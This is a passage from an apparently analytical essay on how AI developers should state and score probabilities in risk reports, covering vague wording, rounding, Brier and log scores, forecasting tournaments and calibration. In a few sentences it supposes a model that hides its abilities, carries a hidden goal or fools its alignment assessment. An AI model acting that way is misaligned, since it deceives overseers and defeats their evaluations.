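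The directive's most serious gap is that it doesn't require anyone to score forecasts. Under its accuracy standard, clear wording "permits assessment for accuracy", but the review programme grades reports on how well they follow the standards. The U.S. Code's *Collection, Analysis, and Sharing of Intelligence* requires a yearly report to Congress on complaints under the directive, but complaints are a poor substitute for a forecasting record. If AI developers copied only the directive's vocabulary, their judgments would be easier to grade, but nobody would be required to grade them.

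The Canadian office offers a better model. A developer's staff could attach a probability to every forecast in the internal version of a risk report, and an outside evaluator could later record which forecasts came true and publish the average score. Most of the forecasts would have to concern outcomes that will be known within months, such as the next model's test results or whether attacks on safeguards succeed. A good record on these would give readers some reason to trust the developer's judgment, but it would be much weaker evidence that the developer can judge the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened.

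## What does vague wording cost the people who must decide?

Vague wording can harm decision-makers in three ways. They may infer a different probability than the author intended. They don't get the more precise knowledge the author may have had. And because nobody can grade a vague judgment, they don't find out which authors deserve their trust.

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance of success" (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, 2018). The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant that the odds were favourable. If he had been given the 30% estimate, he might still have approved the invasion, but he would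 have known that his military advisers expected it to fail.

Anthropic's February rating for automated research also depended on a loosely defined word, because it relied mainly on the staff survey that counted any chance below 50% as "unlikely".

### How differently do people read the same words?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, officially defines its probability terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether readers understood the terms as the panel intended. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they asked for a best estimate of the intended probability, and for the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

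One group got no explanation of the terms, and a second could click to open the official table. A third saw the official range printed beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range, 5 or 10 percentage points wide, within the official one. The results table pools the first two groups, which had no ranges printed beside the terms, and separately pools the last two, which did.

| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate without ranges in the text | Median estimate with ranges in the text |
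|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the probability ranges weren't printed, readers' median estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same, and more than three times the panel's upper limit for "very unlikely". Individual readings also varied a lot, and a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

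Awkward sentences may explain some of the errors at the low end. To get enough examples, Budescu and colleagues reworded four sentences, some into double negatives. One said it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. But only one of the three "very unlikely" sentences was reworded, and they found no systematic differences between sentences using the same term.

The official table helped only a little. About 14% of the ranges given by volunteers who could consult it fell entirely within the official range, compared with 6% in the group that got no explanation. Printing ranges in the text worked better, reducing the share of best estimates that conflicted with the official meanings from 53% to 41%. An AI developer that defines "very low" in an appendix should expect many readers to miss or ignore the definition. It should put the range beside the rating, though some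 readers will still misread the rating.

A later study of 10,000 people in 24 countries had similar results. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of participants understood the terms as the panel intended, and 40% did when the terms came with numbers. Fordham University, where Budescu works, says that most participants took "very likely" to mean about 70%, and that adding numbers doubled the share who read the most extreme terms correctly.

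People in these experiments tended to interpret extreme terms as closer to the middle of the scale. If readers of AI reports do the same, a developer that writes "very unlikely" to mean 0.01% may alarm people more than it intends. Officials who read such reports professionally may do better than the public, but the members of Sherman Kent's board were also professionals, and they differed by 60 percentage points on what "serious possibility" meant.

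Choosing the ranges more carefully would help. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tested scales based on evidence about how people interpret the words. Readers understood these scales better than the official ones used by the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence. A developer could ask a sample of officials what they take "very low" to mean before attaching a range to it.

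### How much information does rounding destroy?

Even a reader who knows which range a word covers can't tell where in that range the author's estimate lies. Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers gave percentages on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

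Friedman and colleagues then rounded every forecast to the midpoint of the band it fell in and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal bands, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. Three bands correspond roughly to low, moderate and high confidence, and two correspond to phrases like "we assess", which imply only that something is more likely than not. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average.

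| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Directive 203's seven terms | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% worse | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |

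Using the official American probability terms instead of exact percentages reduced accuracy by less than 1% for forecasters as a whole. This supports using a defined scale with enough categories more strongly than it supports using exact percentages. Accuracy falls much more when there are only two or three categories. A developer that rates nearly everything "low" or "very low" is close to using only two, and its readers may lose even more accuracy because they don't know where one category ends and the other begins.

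Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most accuracy because their numbers contained the most detail. The averages probably exaggerate their loss. If something doesn't happen, rounding a 1% forecast to 7% raises its score from 0.0001 to about 0.005, which is some 50 times worse, although both scores are excellent. The median increases in superforecasters' scores were 142% with two bands, 10% with seven equal bands and 2% with the directive's terms.

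The effect of rounding also depended on where a forecast fell on the scale. When Friedman and colleagues used seven equal bands, rounding superforecasters' estimates of 14% or less made their scores 86% worse on average, compared with under 2% for estimates near 50%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding these low estimates made the average score 3.4% worse but slightly improved the median, probably because many of the estimates were too extreme. Nearly all ratings of catastrophic AI risk belong in this lowest band. Replacing a developer's figure with "very low" could therefore lose a lot of information if its staff forecast like superforecasters, but might lose very little if they forecast like most volunteers.

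Friedman and colleagues sorted the questions into 11 regions and 15 topics, but neither region nor topic did much to predict how much detail the forecasts contained. For 42% of the questions, grouping the forecasts into seven equal bands lost some of that detail. Education and numeracy also explained very little of the difference between forecasters, but an hour's training and working in a team helped. AI companies could therefore ask most of their safety staff for percentages, not just the mathematicians.

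The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the study can't show how precisely anyone can judge risks several years away. It also compares numerical forecasts only with rounded ones, rather than with the judgments people would have made if they had written in words from the start.

### When does a safeguard pay for itself?

In a hypothetical example, a developer reports that the risk of a disaster costing $100 billion is "very low". An official must decide whether to require a $50 million safeguard that would eliminate the risk. The safeguard pays for itself if the chance of disaster is above 0.05% ($50 million / $100 billion).

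| What the developer meant | Expected loss without the safeguard | Better decision | Expected cost of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | Skip it | $40 million |
| 1% | $1 billion | Buy it | $950 million |

When a report calls a risk "very low," two officials can make opposite decisions and both say they followed it. An official who takes the phrase to mean 0.01% will skip the safeguard, and another who takes it to mean 1% will buy it.

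An official who notices the ambiguity can limit the damage. If she thinks the two meanings are equally likely, the average chance of disaster is 0.505%, so she should buy the safeguard. Half the time she will waste $40 million, so the ambiguity costs her $20 million on average. She should buy the safeguard even when the meanings aren't equally likely, as long as there is more than about a 4% chance that the developer meant 1%. The much larger loss of $950 million falls on an official who doesn't suspect a second meaning. People assume that everyone understands such words in the same way, which Budescu and colleagues call an "illusion of communication".

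Suppose instead that the safeguard costs $600 million, perhaps because it requires a long delay to a release. It is then worth buying only if the risk is above 0.6%, so the same official should skip it. If the developer meant 1%, skipping it costs her $400 million more in expectation than buying it would. The ambiguity now costs her $200 million on average. The developer could remove it by writing one more sentence, whereas reducing real uncertainty about an AI model may take years of research.

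Such mistakes barely affect accuracy scores. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.01% will have an average Brier score only about 0.0001 worse than one who says 1%. The tournament results may therefore greatly understate the harm vagueness does when a decision depends on small probabilities.

In an earlier manuscript of their paper, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) accept that greater accuracy will not always improve decisions, and that moving an estimate from 70% to 80% might often make no difference. They argue that analysts should keep the detail anyway, because nobody can know in advance which decisions will depend on it. The official with the $50 million safeguard doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1% or 5%, but an official considering a $3 billion safeguard does.

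### Whose judgment deserves trust?

If two evaluators disagree about a model, an official would like to give more weight to the one who has been right more often, but vague wording prevents either of them from building a track record. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. Forecasters who seem to have been wrong can also say that the event almost happened or will happen eventually.

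Officials can't make up for a missing record by applying a standard correction, because different groups make opposite mistakes. The Canadian intelligence analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied were underconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found severe overconfidence among 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements that these officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering "50%" to every question.

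Friedman's participants gave quick answers to survey questions, mostly about current facts, while the Canadian analysts wrote finished reports. Even so, the studies' contrasting results make a developer's estimate of 10% hard to interpret. The true chance is probably lower than 10% if the developer resembles the Canadian office, and higher if the developer resembles the surveyed officials. The developer's own record would be the best guide to which correction to make.

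Authors also lose a chance to improve. Friedman had a random group of participants spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't get the information. A company could run the same exercise with its safety staff, but only if it first asked them for judgments that somebody could score.

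### The case against numbers

A number may make its author seem to know more than they do. Friedman and colleagues quote the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". He thinks the analyst is relying on gut feeling. If a developer published a probability of "0.3%" for a catastrophe that has never happened, readers might reasonably think the developer had counted or measured something.

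There may also be nothing to base a number on. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from a reference class (a set of similar past cases), but some events may not have one. John Stuart Mill thought probabilities had no real value without large amounts of reliable data, and John Maynard Keynes wrote of some questions that "We simply do not know." Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the counterargument that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it looks unique depends on how one defines the reference class.

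This reply works well for elections and wars, because forecasters can draw on many earlier ones. It works less well for a catastrophe caused by a new kind of AI. One person might compare it to an industrial accident and another to the arrival of a more capable species, and their estimates could differ a thousandfold. The science doesn't settle which comparison is better. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus about the most advanced AI and attributes it to the speed of technological change.

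A number can also pull later estimates toward it, an effect known as anchoring. Suppose an outside evaluator working alone would have put a risk at 5%. After reading the developer's figure of 0.1%, it might settle on 1%. Officials might then take two estimates that look fairly close as confirmation, although the second was not independent. A phrase like "very low" may have some of the same effect, but it gives the evaluator no exact figure to adjust from.

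People tend to drop the qualifications when they quote numbers. A developer may write "somewhere between 0.01% and 1%, and we have little confidence in this range". A news story may shorten this to "about 0.1%", and a year later a consultant may put 0.1% into a spreadsheet without knowing where it came from. The phrase "very low" has an advantage here, because it gives people no number to copy.

### Do numbers mislead the people who use them?

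Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers create an "illusion of rigor". Participants read invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. Some saw the chances in words such as "likely", while others saw percentages such as 65%. They then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information. If numbers create this illusion, the percentages should have made people more willing to act and less willing to wait.

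The percentages tended to have the opposite effect. Among 1,458 people recruited online, they reduced support for acting by 0.45 points. Among 199 students at a military education programme who saw only the hostage proposal, average support for acting was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. In the main sample of 208 national security officials, support for acting fell by only 0.10 points overall, which could easily have been due to chance.

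These results are evidence against the fear that numbers make decision-makers reckless, but they don't show that numbers improve decisions, because the cautious choice is sometimes wrong. The probabilities were also much higher than those in AI risk reports. In the hostage proposal, for instance, the chance that the hostages were at the suspected location ranged from 50% to 80%. Officials who become more cautious when they read "65%" might still treat "0.1%" as zero.

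A second experiment in the same paper provides better evidence for the critics. Participants estimated the chances that statements about foreign policy and national security were true, using either percentages or seven standard phrases. Those who used percentages were more overconfident, and the effect was strongest among the least accurate. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser think training may be able to correct this.

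Some participants in Friedman's larger survey answered in words instead of numbers. He concluded that this made no meaningful difference, because they were clearly overconfident too. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. But statements they said had a "remote chance" of being true were true only 12% of the time, compared with 32% for statements that other participants rated at 10%. The comparison is rough, since the phrase covers a range and the questions were partly different. Still, it gives some reason to worry that people do worse with numbers than with words at the low end of the scale, where AI developers would use numbers most.

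### Ranges, confidence and what remains of the objection

Budescu and colleagues recommend that authors give each phrase a numerical range and narrow it when the evidence is good. A proposal published by the IPCC (2016) would let authors narrow "likely" from 60–85% to 65–75% if the data justified it. Readers do seem to notice when a range is narrower. In the 2009 experiment, volunteers who saw the official range for "very unlikely" typically gave a range 20 percentage points wide, while those who saw a narrower one typically gave a range of 12 points.

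The developer in the safeguard example could write, "The risk is very low, between 0.01% and 1%. Our confidence is low because our tests would probably miss a model that hides its abilities." The official can see that the range extends well above 0.05%, so she should probably buy the $50 million safeguard. She can also see that better tests might change her decision about the $600 million one. If the range were 0.001% to 0.02%, she could skip both. Even a very wide range can be enough for her to decide, because she often needs to know only which side of a threshold the risk is on.

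Ranges deal well with false precision. Anchoring is also manageable in formal reviews, because an outside evaluator can record its own estimate before seeing the developer's. Careless quoting is harder to prevent, but making the range part of the rating would help, because anyone who wanted a single figure would have to remove the range deliberately.

Deep uncertainty is the hardest objection to numerical estimates to answer. The tournament results don't show that anyone can distinguish a 0.01% chance of an unprecedented catastrophe from a 0.1% chance, and staff who have to choose a figure may become more confident than they should be. But the objection also applies to words, because an author who can't say whether the chance is 0.01% or 10% has no good reason to call it "very low". That author should write "we do not know", and officials should then decide how much they are willing to spend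 on protection against a danger nobody can estimate.

Developers usually also have to decide whether to release the model. Friedman and colleagues argue that supporting a high-stakes decision logically requires believing that its chance of success is high enough to justify the downsides. Anthropic's February cost-benefit test was a judgment of this kind, so the company must have had at least a rough idea of how large the risks were and could have published it as a range.

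## Which scoring methods reward a committed judgment?

A developer that agrees to publish probabilities can still publish ones it doesn't believe, such as 0.5% when its staff think 2%. Whether this benefits the developer depends partly on how the forecast will be scored. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best score, on average, by stating what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if any other forecast scores worse on average.

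A scoring rule can look fair and still fail this test. Suppose a developer earns points equal to the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. If it believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70%, it expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points. If it reports 100%, it expects 0.70 points, so the rule rewards it for claiming more certainty than it has.

### How the Brier score rewards honesty

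The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, removes that temptation. Suppose an author believes an event has probability q and states p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A lower score is better. The author cannot change the second term, which reflects how unpredictable the event is. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the author does best by stating q.

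The developer that believes the probability is 2% expects a score of 0.0196 if it reports 2% and 0.0198 if it reports 0.5%. The honest report gets the better (lower) score, but the difference is so small that a developer with anything else to gain from reporting the lower probability will accept the penalty. A proper scoring rule only makes honesty the best way to get a good score, so somebody still has to give developers a reason to care about their scores.

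*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out that strictly proper scoring rules encourage forecasters to honestly report their best judgment, but that judgment may still be poor.

### Telling 1% from 0.1%

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the author gave to what happened, and it is also strictly proper. A perfect forecast scores ln(1) = 0, and every other forecast scores below zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it when the reader cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, because it heavily penalizes an author for giving a tiny probability to something that happens.

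The table shows how much worse an author does on average by stating the wrong probability instead of the true one.

| Stated | True | Penalty, Brier score | Penalty, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.9% | 50% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 2.5% | 1% | 0.000225 | 0.0060 |
| 0% | 1% | 0.0001 | Infinite |

If a danger has a 1% chance of occurring and a forecast says 0.1%, the Brier score penalizes this tenfold underestimate exactly as much as an error near 50%, provided both are off by 0.9 percentage points. The log score penalizes the underestimate almost 90 times as much as the error near 50%, and about twice as much as the opposite error of forecasting 1% when the true chance is 0.1%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may be suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous,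 but that condition hardly applies to AI catastrophes.

The last two rows show that if the true chance is 1%, the Brier score gives a better score to an author who says the event is impossible than to one who says 2.5%. *The problem with the Brier score* gives a similar example and concludes that the score encourages people too much to predict very small or zero probabilities. The derivation above shows that an author who believes 1% still does better by saying 1% than by saying zero, so the criticism goes too far if it means that such an author should say zero. But it is fair when officials are comparing two evaluators who are both somewhat wrong, as they usually will be. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* also favors the log score for rare events such as droughts in Britain.

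The infinite penalty means that one careless "0%" could ruin a record permanently. An organiser can prevent this by refusing any forecast below 0.1%. An author with a lower estimate will then state 0.1%, and readers will know that it means "0.1% or less". This is better than putting a floor under the score, so that nobody does worse than if they had said 0.1%. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes how to train AI agents to forecast, proves that such a floor makes the log score improper. The damage is largest at the low probabilities AI developers would be forecasting, because anyone who believes a probability is below about 0.27% does best by stating zero.

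### Three hundred trials for one event

No scoring rule can compensate for how rarely catastrophes occur. If an event has a 1% chance of occurring in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is 0.99 to the power n, which falls to 5% after about 300 trials. For an event with a 0.1% chance, it takes about 3,000. If ten developers each made one forecast a year, it would take about 30 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one 1% event, and about 300 years for a 0.1% event. One event would still not be enough to tell whether the rate was 1% or 3%.

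After 300 trials without an incident, the evidence favours a forecast of 0.1% over a forecast of 1% by about 15 to 1, provided the trials are independent. A million conversations with one model count as only one trial of whether it has a hidden goal, because the model either has the goal or doesn't. If each trial is a year, the models and their safeguards will have changed too much for the years to be comparable long before anyone has collected 300 of them.

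Nobody can score estimates of catastrophe directly in time to help an official. The practical alternative is to score the same authors on claims that events will settle within months.

### Scoring nearer claims

The table gives four kinds of claim that a developer or an outside evaluator could make in every report. The numbers are invented.

| Claim | What the author states | Who settles it | How the author could spoil it |
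|---|---|---|---|
| The next model's score on a hacking test | 20% that it is below 30%, 60% that it is from 30% to 45%, 20% that it is higher | An outside evaluator runs the test | A developer running its own test stops improving the prompts once the score reaches the favoured band |
| Time until somebody breaks a new safeguard | 10% within a day, 30% within a week, 70% within three months | Paid attackers, with a referee to confirm the break | The developer hires few attackers or pays them badly |
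| Serious incidents in the next six months | 50% for none, 35% for one or two, 15% for more | A reviewer counts them from the company's logs | The company stops looking for incidents |
| The outside reviewer's findings | 25% that the reviewer rejects the report's claim about hidden abilities | The published review | The developer negotiates the wording |

The rules above also work for claims with several possible outcomes. In the first row, suppose the next model scores 40%. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for all three bands, which gives 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.24. The log score uses only the probability assigned to the band that came up, which gives ln(0.6), or about −0.51.

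The third row needs the most care. Anthropic took about three months to discover the first of its test incidents, and a developer that has forecast "none" has a reason to search less hard, because finding an incident would prove it wrong. An outside reviewer with access to the logs reduces this problem. Having the developer forecast what the reviewer will find is better still in one respect, since the developer can score well by being frank about its weak points.

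People outside the companies have already forecast some of these things. In December 2024, the group Sage ran a survey on how AI would develop by the end of 2025. Four of the survey's eleven questions concerned the risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog on which one participant later graded her own answers. Any developer could answer such questions about its own next model, but it should probably not also judge which answers were correct, because a "High" rating given as a precaution is weak evidence of what the model can do.

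Even careful authors can find it hard to grade their own forecasts unambiguously. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025 and later checked its early predictions, including one about how quickly AI systems would become able to complete longer programming tasks. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central projection from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph the group had published, which contained an error. The group disclosed both figures, but a less scrupulous author could have reported only the first, which is a good reason to deposit the exact forecast with someone else.

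### Does skill on near questions carry over?

The best evidence so far is discouraging. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on these threats and others were superforecasters from earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the rest of the century. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 were known. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

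A similar pattern appeared in the survey for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who expected AI to surpass humans at every cognitive task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

We can't yet tell from near-term accuracy which side of the argument to believe, but these results don't show that good near-term forecasters are bad at judging catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, the best and worst groups of participants also differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little variation in skill to correlate with anything else.

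Individual participants in that tournament failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so people who expected little to change did well. A scheme for AI developers that asked only about slow-moving quantities would reward the same expectation. People who hold it are the most likely to miss a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would break from the trend.

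The surprises in this tournament came from progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, for log scores of about −3.8 and −2.5. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Officials concerned about AI risk should probably give more weight to a forecasting record on AI questions than to one on questions such as the price of hydrogen.

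Authors can also explicitly link near and distant claims by forecasting the distant event twice, once for each possible result of a nearer test. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI research was to speed up threefold. The median forecast was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters, assuming tests showed AI systems outdoing human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Both groups thought better-than-human scores on day-long tasks would reveal little, because many of them already expected such scores by 2027.

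A risk report could use the same form, with a developer writing that its estimate of a serious loss of control is 0.1%, but would be 2% if a model fooled its alignment assessment in a planned trial. The trial's result can be scored soon, and readers would know in advance from the second figure how much a bad result should worry them. Nobody can score the 2% itself, so readers would still have to extrapolate from near-term claims to distant ones, though less far.

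### What have tournaments and markets shown?

The best-known evidence that scoring can identify good forecasters comes from a four-year competition run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, an account that favours the Good Judgment Project, reports that the project beat four other academic and industry teams by 35% to 72%. The rounding study used the project's forecasts.

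*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls the common claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30% a misconception. The comparison was between the project's best method of combining forecasts and a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where analysts traded shares that paid out in points if an event happened. When the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, so much of the advantage seems to have come from how the project combined the forecasts.

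The analysts' market was more accurate than their own agencies' reports. On 99 questions drawn from 41 reports, the market's probabilities missed the outcome by an average of 30 percentage points. Experienced analysts who read the reports and inferred probabilities from the wording missed by an average of 42. But only four of the market's 15 forecasts between 60% and 80% came true.

*Too soon to tell* objects that the market had advantages over the reports. Its forecasters had volunteered, so they may have been unusually good with numbers. They got clear feedback on their accuracy and could update their forecasts, while report authors often had to meet a policymaker's deadline. These objections weaken the case for markets over reports, but the advantage of getting feedback is a reason to use scoring.

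In the 2022 tournament, too, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than their individual forecasts. A developer could therefore collect estimates from its staff separately and publish the median and the spread. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts about AI, so a median alone would leave out a lot of information.

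Forecasts of AI progress have had mixed results. For 2025, the survey's median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, predicted about half the actual revenue, and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The panel that Murphy and colleagues describe gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the panel's 60% gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but that score doesn't reflect the experts' apparent surprise about the date, which a question with several deadlines would have captured.

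In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest programming tasks that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives median answers of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months left in the year, the forecasts already looked too low. A developer that knew its unreleased models' results could presumably have forecast much more accurately, and forecasting scores are one of the few ways it could demonstrate that knowledge without revealing the models.

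### AI forecasters as a cheap baseline

A forecaster's score is hard to interpret alone because some questions are much easier than others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise, where a perfect record is no evidence of skill. Comparing forecasters on the same questions solves this problem, and AI systems now make such comparisons easy.

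In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relied on statistical extrapolation. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a similar result in a more direct contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, where ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, well within chance. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, noted that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest that August.

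The choice of system matters. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. It is also unclear how well AI systems forecast without a market price to copy. On many ForecastBench questions, forecasters can see the current prediction market price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. The next score on a developer's private hacking test has no market price, so AI systems may do worse on such questions.

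AI forecasters would still make a useful baseline. Somebody could give a good one everything a developer has published and ask it the same questions. If the developer can't beat it, even with internal test results and staff, the developer's published probabilities add nothing to what readers could have worked out for themselves. If the developer consistently wins, readers have some evidence that its probabilities reflect its private knowledge. The baseline shouldn't be the developer's own model, which might have been trained on internal material or have a reason to misjudge its own behaviour.

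### Prizes for coming first

When scores matter, some people will try to raise theirs without becoming better forecasters. A common mistake is to give the whole reward to the winner. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

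The winner of a 2017 contest to predict basketball results said he modelled what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Even the Good Judgment Project awarded superforecaster status by rank.

When the danger is rare, a prize for the year's best AI risk forecaster would nearly always go to whoever gave it the lowest probability. Suppose one evaluator reports a 1% chance of catastrophe this year and another reports 0%, even though both believe the chance is 1%. The second evaluator wins unless the catastrophe happens.

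The simplest remedy is to reward each author according to their own score, regardless of rank. For cases where there can be only one prize, Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks the winner without randomness always makes honest reporting strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which better scores give better odds. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance of the prize. The one with the better Brier score then gains probability equal to half the difference between the two scores, and the other loses the same amount.

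| What the first forecaster states | Her chance if the best score wins | Her chance in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, her real belief | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |

The lottery gives forecasters a reason to report honestly, but with only one question it picks the winner almost at random. With many independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues would hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance that the best forecaster gets the prize then approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. But AI risk questions are often far from independent, since one new model can settle a dozen of them at once.

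### Calibration without knowledge

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that it is unsafe for an official to check only whether an author is well calibrated. A forecaster who is allowed to randomise can get as close to perfect calibration as desired, whatever sequence of events occurs. The method requires no knowledge of the subject, so a developer could in principle pass a long calibration test while knowing nothing about AI risk.

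Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, recommend judging experts by the Brier score instead. This is the sum of a calibration score, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and a refinement score, which measures how well the forecaster has separated different cases. They illustrate this with a place where it rains on odd days and is dry on even ones.

| Forecast on odd days | Forecast on even days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
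|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The second forecaster, who only gives the average, is calibrated but much less helpful than the third, who is badly calibrated. Similarly, a developer that gives each of its ten safeguards a 30% chance of failing is calibrated if three fail, but an official can't tell from those estimates which ones to fix.

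The third forecaster's poor calibration is also easy to correct. Foster and Hart prove that readers can do this as they go, by replacing each stated probability with how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that probability before. If a developer's 70% forecasts have come true 40% of the time, an official should read the next "70%" as 40%. Over a long record, this removes the error caused by poor calibration and keeps the forecaster's expertise. This suggests that officials should worry less about a developer that is consistently too optimistic than about one that says the same thing about every model.

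### Easy questions

Using the Brier score instead of calibration still lets a developer score well by forecasting rare incidents. Suppose a developer makes 50 forecasts about incidents that each have a 2% chance, and says 2% every time. Its expected Brier score is 0.0196, far better than the Canadian intelligence analysts' 0.074, although the developer has shown only that it knows the average rate.

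Subtracting a baseline's score on the same questions removes the illusion. Here a baseline forecast of 2% on every question would score the same, so the developer's margin would be zero. The developer still has the same incentive to be honest, because nothing it states can change the baseline's score. Someone other than the developer should choose the questions, and the developer should have to answer all of them. If it skips a question, the organiser can enter the baseline's forecast instead, so that skipping hard questions earns no credit.

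### Warnings that people heed

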